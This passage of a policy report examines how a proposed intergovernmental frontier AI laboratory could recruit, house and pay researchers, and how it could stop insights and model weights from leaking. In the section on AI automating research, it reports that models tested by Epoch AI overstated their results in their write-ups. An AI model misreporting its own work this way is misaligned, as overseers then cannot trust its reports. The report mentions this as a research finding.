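# Staffing an intergovernmental frontier AI laboratory and protecting what it knows

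## The proposals for a shared laboratory

An intergovernmental frontier AI laboratory is a research institution that several states would found, fund and oversee together to build the most capable AI systems. No such laboratory exists, but academics, campaigners and think tanks have published designs for one since 2023. Some are meant to stop a race between companies or between great powers, others to give middle-sized countries a model of their own. Any such laboratory would have to hire from a small pool of researchers whom private companies already pay very highly, and prevent what those researchers know from leaking through any of its member states. These tasks conflict because background checks, secrecy and limits on publishing make a job less attractive to people who can choose where they work.

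### What a frontier laboratory does and what its staff know

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Private companies build them now, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek some way behind. Building one requires a data centre full of specialised chips and a very large collection of text, code and images. During training, software passes this material through a network of numbers and adjusts them after each pass to make the network a little better at predicting what comes next. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to the good attempts. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities, and the company runs it for users, which is called inference. Researchers design the network, choose the mix of data, and test ideas in small experiments before anyone risks money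 on a large run. Engineers keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, explains that most of them rely on this measure because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, and because models tend to become more capable as the computing power behind them grows. The review also reports the objection that this link between computing power and capability is an observed tendency, not a law of nature.

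A thief could want two different things from such a laboratory. The first is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, or retrain it for other purposes, without paying for the original training. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that such copying has no limit and costs nothing, though they add that even the best model in the world is useless to a country without the chips to run it.

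Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train or run models better. Examples include a change to the network's design, a recipe for mixing data, a trick that keeps a large run stable, and the news that a promising idea failed when a company tried it at scale. Researchers can remember much of this and explain it in conversation, so encrypting the disks does not contain it. Goldstein and Salib mention Silicon Valley house parties as a well-known place for it to spread between companies.

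Leaked insights can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights. Newer models will overtake a stolen model, but the recipient of an insight can use it in every model they train afterwards to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and someone finds a method that halves the computing power needed for the same result. A model that used to take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP now takes 0.9 × 10^24, so anyone who knows the method can train it without breaking the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues note that this is why treaty drafters expect to revise their thresholds regularly. One draft has the member states meet at least once a year to do so, and two specialists on computing thresholds think revisions may be necessary every couple of months.

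### The designs in order of date

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or beats people at most valuable work.) The states that sign its treaty would outlaw training runs above a threshold everywhere else and require cloud-computing companies to block them. The suggested threshold is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, so the ban would cover models well below today's leading ones. The United States and China might lead, with membership open to all states. MAGIC would first build models no more capable than existing ones and prove them safe. It would then slowly build more capable models, stopping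 whenever it could not prove them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues envisage a single highly secure site or, if that isn't possible, a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They give no budget or headcount and do not address whether the ban is politically feasible. They do warn that if MAGIC learned to get the same ability out of smaller models and the technique leaked, others could use it to make the largest models much more powerful. To prevent this, they propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from the member states.

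In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published its first report on a "CERN for AI" for Europe, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. *Building CERN for AI*, the fuller design it published in January 2025, describes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Part of the research would go to outside universities and companies under programme directors with wide freedom, on the model of the American defence research agency ARPA, and part to in-house teams, where security is easier to manage. The laboratory would not have to work at the frontier from the start, but it is designed to be able to reach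 it.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), written for the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a third laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), as part of a much larger plan. Miotti also co-wrote MAGIC. The plan's first phase consists of national laws intended to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The second sets up international institutions so that those controls survive rivalry between states, and the third develops the science for powerful AI that stays under human control. GUARD would work under a ban on competitors. Bilge had already proposed a similar body, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, in a separate draft treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only that laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

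In April 2025, Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher in Hong Kong and a law professor in Houston, argued for a laboratory with two members, the United States and China. They argue that either country could end the race by giving the other its best model for free, if the other could trust that it was getting the best one. A joint laboratory would remove that doubt as long as it stayed ahead of every other laboratory. They propose merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments direct their AI investment to the merged laboratory. Each country would get its own version of the model and roughly half of the computing power for running it. They do not specify a budget. They see leaks of ideas between the two countries' researchers as one of the benefits, although a private company would consider them a loss.

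The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, first approached the idea of a shared laboratory as part of a treaty. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written by Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors in 2024, sorts AI development by risk. According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, work above a "tolerable" level of risk could take place only in an international joint laboratory, and work above an "unacceptable" level could not take place anywhere until adequate safeguards existed. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares such a laboratory with a purely national "Manhattan Project" for AGI. It proposes running the laboratory on the model of biosafety level 4 laboratories, the strictest class of facility for handling dangerous germs. It also discusses how to prevent leaks and what the laboratory should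 do if its own work revealed a threat to global security.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2025 are for countries other than the United States and China. In September Public AI (2025) presented a brief by Joshua Tan and three co-authors for an international public-private frontier laboratory, with the aircraft maker Airbus as the precedent. In November 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its intended members are "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI resources that are too small to compete alone. By its figures, the United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many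 countries share it, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users in each country. The *Blueprint* projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Instead of trying to match American spending, the partnership would bet on cleverer methods. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier for less money this way, which also gives some idea of what an algorithmic insight can be worth.

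The most recent design, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), was published in January as work in progress, with a warning that many of its specifics are surely wrong. It draws on Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s on. The founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states could buy in later, and the founders would encourage China to join. Votes would depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to decide most matters alone. Releasing weights or deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Members would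 stop all frontier training outside the project, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If the technology allows, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights, so that no single state could take the model. The design has no similar protection for insights, which staff from every founder country would still take home.

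### Exclusive and competing laboratories

The proposals differ in membership and funding, but for staffing it matters more whether anyone else may do the same work. MAGIC, GUARD and Intelsat for AGI are exclusive laboratories, whose member states would ban frontier development everywhere else on their territory. The joint laboratory in CIGI's framework convention is also exclusive, at least for work above the tolerable level of risk. CERN for AI, the US-China laboratory, the Airbus-style laboratory and the bridge powers' partnership are competing laboratories, which would work alongside private companies.

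An exclusive laboratory would be the only place where researchers could legally train the largest models, so it could recruit them without matching what OpenAI used to pay. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore expect MAGIC to attract the best people through its sole access to resources, its research, its reputation and its funding. They discuss recruitment in a single sentence, and it needs little more under their assumptions.

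A laboratory that competes with private companies must recruit people who hold offers from them, and the best-paid researchers at those companies earn millions of dollars a year. It must outbid the companies or offer something they cannot. Goldstein and Salib say their laboratory would have to offer the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most resources. Their plan depends on recruiting well, because each government would trust the arrangement only while the joint laboratory was the best in the world. The Centre for Future Generations lists money for competitive pay among the things its institution must have at the start. Abecassis and colleagues count on substantial salaries and an inspiring purpose to bring researchers home.

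This difference also affects secrecy. People who leave a competing laboratory can go straight to a rival that wants what they know, so every resignation could also leak insights. If someone leaves an exclusive laboratory, no one in the member states can lawfully hire them for what they know. The insights would still be valuable to anyone there willing to break the ban and to any state outside it, probably more valuable than now because fewer people would have them.

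The ban would remove more of the competition for staff if more countries joined. Under Forethought's plan, a country that goes on training frontier models loses its share of the benefits and its AI trade with the members, but its laboratories stay open and can go on hiring. If China declined the invitation, Chinese companies would still be competing for staff. MAGIC would not restrict narrow AI, such as systems for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, and the companies that make those systems could employ many of the same people. An exclusive laboratory could therefore pay less than today's companies do, but competition for staff would still limit how little it could pay.

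Intelsat for AGI does not fit neatly into this division, because the project it proposes would be exclusive but might not employ the researchers. Forethought would contract the development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The scientists could then stay on a private payroll, and the member states would pay their market salaries through the contract. This avoids assembling a team from nothing, but it leaves most of the project's insights in the heads of people who work for a company in one member state. Forethought expects the project's international character to attract talented Americans who would hesitate to join a purely national government effort, and to make them more willing to accept burdensome security. That is plausible, but Forethought offers no evidence for it.

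To be exclusive, MAGIC needs the states that host today's leading companies to ban those companies' main line of work. A competing laboratory would need only a handful of willing governments with enough money, and could open next year. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans, which would lead to a treaty and then to the laboratory. In that order, the companies' researchers would lose their frontier work before MAGIC could offer them any, and some would have taken other jobs or moved abroad by the time it opened.

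### Where matters stand in late 2026

No government appears to have committed to a shared frontier laboratory of either kind. The EU has come closest in its language. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a CERN for AI, and in November 2025 the Commission started a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute that links existing research centres and gives scientists access to computing power, data and funding so that they can use AI in their own fields. It was not set up to train frontier models.

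European governments have put far more into hardware. The Centre for Future Generations calculated in early 2025 that the EU's "AI Factories", public computing centres for start-ups and academics, could each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of the best chips. OpenAI and others were then building clusters of more than 100,000. Five planned "Gigafactories" would close much of that gap. Abecassis and colleagues, who want the partnership to use them, say each would have over 100,000 chips by 2027. The Gigafactories would give a shared laboratory somewhere to train its models, but nobody has yet begun to hire the people to train them.

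## Deciding who is needed and what would attract them

### How many people, and for what work

Few of these proposals give a headcount. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' first report on the idea, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues assume 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year each. They give the number in a footnote to their cost estimate, without breaking it down by role or explaining how they arrived at it. Staff account for €4.5 billion of the three-year total of €31.5 billion. Doubling the headcount would raise the total only to €36 billion, so the laboratory would probably run out of suitable candidates before it ran out of money.

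Today's AI companies are the obvious comparison, though their headcount figures vary in quality. Anthropic stated its headcount in the registration filing for its stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Tetley (2026) reported a figure for OpenAI that two unnamed people gave the Financial Times, and an older OpenAI figure comes from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates Google DeepMind's headcount from workforce data.

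| Company | Earlier headcount | Headcount in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 940 (end of 2024) | about 5,300 (September) | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | 375 (February 2023) | about 4,500 (March), with a plan for about 8,000 by year's end | Pasricha; Tetley |
| Google DeepMind | 1,917 (2023) | about 4,000 (March) | Revelio Labs |

A staff of 3,000 would have been three times Anthropic's in late 2024, and would be a little over half of its 5,300 now. But a good part of a company's workforce sells things. Of the 406 vacancies at Anthropic that the job tracker TrueUp listed in July 2026, 148 were for software engineers, 49 for sales staff, 41 for business operations and programme management, 26 for researchers and 23 for finance. Vacancies show where a company is growing, which may differ from the work its existing staff do. If the whole workforce had the same mix, roughly 2,300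 of the 5,300 would be engineers or researchers, and many of those would work on products. By this rough estimate, 3,000 people would be enough for a serious frontier laboratory without a large sales force.

Companies have also built frontier models with far fewer people. OpenAI had 375 employees in the month before it released GPT-4, not counting the Microsoft staff who built and ran the data centres. In November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "talent density beats talent mass". According to the investors' research site Contrary Research, the company had just grown from about 300 to 950 people in under a year and had then slowed its hiring to keep quality up. It has since grown more than fivefold, but its revenue also increased greatly, so this growth is weak evidence of how many people the research alone needs.

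Some posts will be much harder to fill than others. Juijn and colleagues want a chief scientist and a team of programme directors to lead the research, a head of infrastructure, and a chief executive or chair who can get decisions out of governments. Their proposed laboratory would own about 200,000 of Nvidia's "superchips" (each holds two AI chips), on at most five campuses. Juijn and colleagues expect the head of infrastructure to come straight from a large technology company, because European public bodies have never built anything like this, and they say few people are qualified. Research engineers would turn the scientists' ideas into code that runs on such a cluster. Security staff would guard the data centres, check them for intruders, control access to the model weights and run a programme against insider threats. The laboratory would also need well-educated people to check models'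 answers on difficult technical tasks, which has largely replaced cheap data labelling. Juijn and colleagues think Europe has an advantage in this work.

### How far AI now replaces researchers

Any estimate of headcount depends on a guess about how much of the research people will still do. Two tests from October 2026 give rather different impressions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew the conclusions, so the test mostly measured research judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

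In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

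These findings are compatible, because models may now be better than most researchers at choosing what to try next within a given problem but still weak at finding an idea that changes how everyone trains models. If so, a laboratory can manage with fewer people to plan and run experiments, but it still needs people who invent methods and people who notice exaggerated claims in a model's output. Epoch AI tested only one method, and another might have suited the models better. The result is still a concern for the bridge powers' partnership, because its bet on cleverer methods would make it depend most on the kind of researcher that AI has so far replaced least.

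A laboratory without the best models also needs more people, because its rivals use theirs to do part of their research. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. A new laboratory in Europe would have to use whatever models companies chose to sell, or those whose weights anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that downloadable models lag the best ones by about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. If models improve at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, a six-month lag would leave the downloadable ones a quarter as efficient at choosing experiments. The laboratory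 would need more staff or more chips to make up the difference.

Buying access to a rival's released model would narrow the gap, but the supplier can withdraw the service, and researchers who ask the model for help with an unpublished training method are sending that method to a competitor. An exclusive laboratory could avoid these risks if its treaty gave it the companies' existing models.

None of this has yet led the companies to employ fewer people. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the best models to help them, are also growing fastest. But the three-month doubling makes any staffing plan short-lived. Governments could easily take two years to negotiate a laboratory, which is long enough for eight doublings at that rate. It would be sensible to recruit the leaders and inventors early and leave the number of research engineers open.

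### Where the researchers are

Most of the people such a laboratory would want to hire work for AI companies in a few cities in the United States and western Europe. Juijn and colleagues cite a study that places 55 per cent of top AI talent in the United States and the United Kingdom. Europe produces 12 per cent of the world's top-tier AI undergraduates, and the United States produces 18 per cent. Of the AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe, 71 per cent still work there and more than 13 per cent have left for the United States. Juijn and colleagues suspect that Europe keeps an even smaller proportion of the very best, because companies offer them millions of dollars in stock.

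Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. They conclude that the bridge powers might "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers, perhaps a majority. For the count, they took the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025 and used public biographies to find where each person came from and worked.

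People count toward the 87 if they either come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. A French scientist who has spent thirty years in California counts, and so does an American professor in Toronto. Abecassis and colleagues don't say how many qualify by workplace and how many by origin alone. Only those who qualify by workplace already live in a country that might join, and even they may not live in a member state, because the count covers every country except the United States and China.

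The list is also a doubtful guide to whom a laboratory should hire. Researchers choose their own labels on Google Scholar, and citations accumulate over a career, which favours senior academics and people who built widely used tools. An engineer who has kept a training run stable on 100,000 chips may have published nothing about it, because frontier companies rely on trade secrets, as is acknowledged elsewhere in the note.

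Above all, a person's origin does not show that they are willing to return. Many of the 87 have presumably turned down chances to go back. A survey asking researchers abroad whether they would return for a specific city, salary and number of chips would be better evidence, as would a record of how many came back for earlier public programmes. Abecassis and colleagues provide neither, so they have not established their claim that the brain drain "is reversible when infrastructure meets values".

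Leading researchers change jobs readily, but mostly to join rivals or found companies. Fortune (2026) listed several departures from Google DeepMind. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Semafor reported that venture capital firms routinely fund start-ups on the founders' pedigree alone. A shared laboratory would therefore compete both with companies like OpenAI and with the chance to found one. Silver's choice of London is mildly encouraging for Europe, since it shows that a researcher with many options may stay.

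### Computing power, and why Meta still struggled

Apart from pay, computing power is the most obvious attraction. Juijn and colleagues say that academics have moved to companies largely because they want to test ideas at a scale universities cannot afford, and that AI companies advertise their chips to recruits. They also point to CERN, which they say employs some 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists, although most physicists who use CERN are employed by universities at home. The comparison makes an AI laboratory that has to compete with companies look more attractive than it would be, because CERN's collider is the only machine of its kind and no company is offering physicists a larger one.

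Companies keep offering AI researchers larger machines. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. At the 2026 rate, it would spend CERN for AI's entire three-year budget in a little over two months. But much of Alphabet's spending serves its users, and a recruit will care more about how much computing power they can use themselves. Dividing 200,000 superchips equally among 3,000 staff would give each person about 67, far more than a university can offer. In practice, the leadership would split the chips among three to ten research programmes, and one large training run could occupy a whole campus for weeks.

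A laboratory can use this attraction before its own hardware is ready. *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* (Centre for Future Generations) suggests that teams start on rented cloud computing and the smaller AI Factories, then move to the Gigafactories as they open.

Meta had plenty of chips, and in 2025 it made some of the largest pay offers the industry had seen. Abecassis and colleagues say it still appears to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They devote one cautious sentence to this and don't compare Meta's staff with anyone else's. Bad management or a wrong technical bet would look much the same from outside. Whatever the cause, Meta did not catch up, even though it had more money and chips than any of the proposed competing laboratories would have at the start.

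### Leaders whom others will follow

Respected scientists attract colleagues, and a public body can afford a few of them. The UK's AI safety institute hired Geoffrey Irving and the US institute hired Paul Christiano, both well-known safety researchers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) recruited Yoshua Bengio as a scientific director. Juijn and colleagues say these three appointments were instrumental in attracting other technical staff, which is plausible, but they give no figures for applications or hires before and after them.

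ARIA also asked less of Bengio than a new laboratory would. He joined a £59 million programme that aims to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and he didn't have to give up his position in Montreal, which he still listed as his affiliation in late 2025. ARIA mainly funds teams elsewhere, and CERN for AI would do the same for part of its research. But the people who train a shared laboratory's largest models would have to join full time.

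Colleagues can also follow a leader who leaves. Fortune reported that two of Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him out of DeepMind. By hiring one such person, the laboratory may therefore gain a small team that already works well together, but it may lose that team if the person leaves.

### Mission and freedom

The AI Security Institute in London is the best evidence that people will accept much less money for work they consider important. The British government founded it in 2023 to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Its roughly 100 employees come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Except for senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads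 the team that attacks models' safeguards, had studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a job in San Francisco. The institute's co-founder, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value later rose many times over.

The institute offered recruits more than its mission. The Centre for Future Generations credits computing power, autonomy and the chance to work on big projects with drawing people from industry. Staff also get to examine models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen. Even so, The Star calls recruiting a challenge.

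It is hard to say how far the example applies to CERN for AI, which would need thirty times as many people, because nobody knows how many researchers would make the same sacrifice. People who see a job as a tour of duty also expect to leave, which suits an institute that tests one model after another better than a laboratory whose staff need to remember why last year's training run failed.

A shared laboratory's mission might also be less attractive than testing models to protect the public. Abecassis and colleagues expect researchers who dislike opaque corporate development to join a responsible, democratic alternative, but also list stronger military capabilities among the benefits for member states. Some of those researchers would object to that, so the founders would do better to decide whether the laboratory will serve military purposes before they hire.

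There is less evidence on freedom to publish. Juijn and colleagues would keep most of their laboratory's research open and put only the sensitive part behind strict security. This would give the laboratory an advantage over companies in recruiting scientists for the open part. But the people who train the most capable models, who are the hardest to recruit, would work in the closed part. The AI Security Institute publishes some of its research but keeps much of it private, and its staff evidently tolerate this.

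Freedom to choose one's own problems may matter as much. When Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left in August 2026, he told the New York Times that being outside a public company would give him more leeway to pursue scientific discoveries. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Dean as saying that "we might make decisions" that do not serve a company's purest financial interests. A publicly funded laboratory could offer the same leeway if its member states did not want products quickly, although Dean himself left to do this work privately.

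### One site or several

Juijn and colleagues would put all the in-house researchers in one place and the chips on separate campuses. Researchers need a lively city with good transport and other AI employers nearby, whereas data centres need land and clean, reliable electricity. American companies already do this, with researchers in California and many data centres in Arizona. Juijn and colleagues favour a single research site because they consider good researchers too scarce to spread out, and because researchers who work together can share what they learn and help several projects at once. They accept that a scattered laboratory would be open to more people and encourage more variety of opinion and more experiments, but they think it would fail to gather enough talent to compete.

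Their evidence for clustering is mostly about money. San Francisco attracts 17 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI, more than twice the share of the whole EU. That does not prove that a laboratory on one site produces better models than one split across three. Abecassis and colleagues also want critical mass, and prefer a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. The Centre for Future Generations' later plan, which has outside teams alongside the central hub, looks the easiest to staff, because people can take part without moving and governments that do not get the hub can still host something.

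Offers from a laboratory in London or Paris are easier to accept because a recruit's partner can find work there, and the recruit can find another job if the laboratory disappoints. But nearby rivals can also hire the recruit away, and the informal talk that makes clusters productive carries insights out of the laboratory. The single secure site that Hausenloy and colleagues imagine for MAGIC would reduce both risks, but fewer people would want to live there. An exclusive laboratory could perhaps accept that drawback, but one with competitors probably needs to be in a city.

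### Signs that recruitment is failing

Total headcount is a poor warning signal, because a laboratory can fill its posts by lowering its standards. Google DeepMind's staff had doubled since 2023, by Revelio Labs' estimate, and the company was still hiring in 2026 when many of its senior people began to leave. On 5 August Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and moments later Dean and several other senior researchers announced that they were leaving. A colleague quoted in another Fortune article (2026) called the period "one of the most damaging stretches of departures in DeepMind's history". Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by then, and some company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the reason. A Google spokesperson told Semafor that the small number of departures would not affect the company's overall course.

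In a new laboratory, trouble would probably appear first in the leadership posts. Juijn and colleagues say that choosing leaders should be the first priority once governments decide to go ahead, since others will wait to see who is in charge. One temporary appointment means little, as the AI Security Institute had an interim director in May 2026 and was working well. But if the posts of chief scientist and head of infrastructure both stayed empty for a year, the laboratory would be building a cluster without the people who know how to use it.

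Refused offers give an earlier warning, but only if somebody records them by role and asks each candidate where they went instead. An overall acceptance rate of 80 per cent could hide the fact that every candidate with experience of a large training run had refused. The candidates' answers would also show what to fix, because people who choose a better-paid job, a laboratory with more chips or their own start-up refuse for different reasons.

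Departures are harder to interpret when staff come for fixed terms, because many will leave on schedule. The laboratory would have to compare each person's stay with the period they had agreed to, and watch for several members of one team leaving within a few weeks. A scientist who goes home after three years as planned has probably trained a successor, but one who leaves for a competitor after six months probably hasn't, and may soon try to recruit former colleagues.

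## Setting pay

### What the companies pay

The most reliable figures on pay come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. It reported $1.7 billion in employee compensation expenses for the third quarter (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That comes to $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. The average covers sales staff and accountants as well as researchers, so researchers probably cost more. The reported total may also be too low, because some of Anthropic's awards may have been shares that employees receive only once the company lists. Private companies often grant such shares, and under American accounting rules they record the cost only at the listing.

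The staff's largest gains have come from shares. Anthropic's final prospectus lists options on 1.77 billion shares, which let employees buy at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which promise shares to employees who stay for an agreed time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values these awards at an average of $43.9 million per employee at the offer price of $83 a share. Option holders still have to pay $2.91 for each share, according to *앤트로픽 상장 '대박'⋯직원 평균 주식 보상 580억원* (정, 2026). Subtracting that cost lowers the average to about $42.9 million.

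This wealth built up over several years, much of it through growth in the share price, and is very unevenly spread. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more each. They would be about 8 per cent of the staff and own at least 17 per cent of the employees' total wealth. The New York Times put their number at 600, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*. 정 quotes an executive who points out that a junior employee who joined early may do better than a senior one who joined just before the listing.

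For the same reason, a person's yearly pay can be a poor guide to their wealth. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, citing a prospectus that Reuters had seen, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock. His stake as a founder was worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price.

Evidence on other companies is thinner and comes from the press. Kabir says that competition for top AI specialists has pushed their yearly packages into seven figures. In 2025 Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year. Such a sum normally depends on staying for several years, so Meta probably never paid most of it. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI told investors its stock-based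 compensation had risen more than fivefold in a year. After Meta hired away some of its researchers, OpenAI also signalled that it would raise pay for some of those who remained. A public laboratory bidding for the same people should expect companies to respond similarly, so it should not assume that pay will stay at today's levels once it begins to recruit.

| Who | Amount | What it covers | Basis |
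|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average employee | $1.28 million a year | Compensation expense, third quarter of 2026, annualised | Company filing, via Kabir |
| Anthropic, average employee | $43.9 million | All outstanding options and stock units at $83 a share | Company filing, via EconoTimes |
| Anthropic's chief executive | $18 million in 2025 | Yearly pay, mostly stock | Company filing, via Stanciuc |
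| One Meta recruit | over $1 billion | Whole package, probably over several years | Press report, via Kabir |
| CERN for AI, average employee | €500,000 a year | Planned cost to the laboratory | Proposal by Juijn and colleagues |
| UK AI Security Institute | at most £145,000 a year | Salary, except for senior leaders | Press report in The Star |

### How public bodies set pay

An average Anthropic employee costs roughly seven times the top ordinary salary at the AI Security Institute. The institute is a national body, and an intergovernmental laboratory would probably follow a different tradition. Evrard (2025) sets out the principles of that tradition in *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, a seminar for CERN's Staff Association. The Noblemaire principle, named after the chairman of a League of Nations committee, requires an organisation to offer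 professional staff enough to attract people from all its member states, including those where salaries are highest. The Flemming principle requires conditions for support staff to be among the best in the local area. People who do work of equal value must also get equal pay, regardless of their nationality or what they would earn at home.

How generous pay is under the Noblemaire principle depends largely on which employers are used for comparison. The United Nations compares its professional salaries with those of the best-paid national civil service, which has long been the American one. An AI laboratory that did the same would compare itself with employers that also struggle to hire AI researchers.

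CERN surveys other employers' salaries every five years to compare them with its own. It uses employers near Geneva for its three lowest grades. For the higher grades, the OECD gathers data from employers in the highest-paying member states. The management and the Staff Association discuss the results, first with each other and then with the member states. The Director-General makes a proposal, and the Council, in which the member states sit, decides. The Council may take the budget into account, so it does not have to raise pay even when CERN's salaries are below those in the survey. Between surveys, CERN adjusts salaries each year for the cost of living in Geneva and for changes in civil servants' pay in Switzerland and the larger member states. The provisional adjustment for 2026 was 1 per cent.

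The surveys found that Swiss high-tech companies paid on average 41 per cent more than CERN in 2010, 31 per cent more in 2015 and 9 per cent more in 2021. In 2010 CERN raised the scale for its higher grades by 2 to 4 per cent to cover an increase in health insurance contributions. It left salary levels unchanged in 2015 and 2021. Evrard speaks for the staff and so has a reason to emphasise the shortfall, which was fairly small by 2021. The gap shrank without a general pay rise at CERN to close it, perhaps because Swiss companies' pay grew slowly or because the surveys changed. Even so, the member states knew in 2015 that the measured gap was 31 per cent and chose not to narrow it. They were able to do this because physicists who want to work on the largest collider can't do so anywhere else.

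An AI laboratory that copied CERN's procedure would misjudge what it needs to pay. The survey covers basic salaries, while AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares. It also covers only employers in member states. If the United Kingdom joined, the survey would include Google DeepMind's London salaries, but unless the United States joined too, it would leave out what Anthropic and OpenAI pay in San Francisco, even though the laboratory would be trying to hire their staff. Five years between reviews is also far too long. Anthropic's whole history falls between CERN's 2021 review and the next one, due in 2027. The laboratory would do better to survey total compensation every year at whichever companies its candidates choose instead.

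CERN's rewards for good work are also small. Since the 2015 review, CERN has been able to make one-off performance payments of 1.15 or 2.15 per cent of a year's salary at the midpoint of the employee's grade. If that midpoint is 10,000 Swiss francs a month, the larger payment is 2,580 francs.

### What tax exemption is worth

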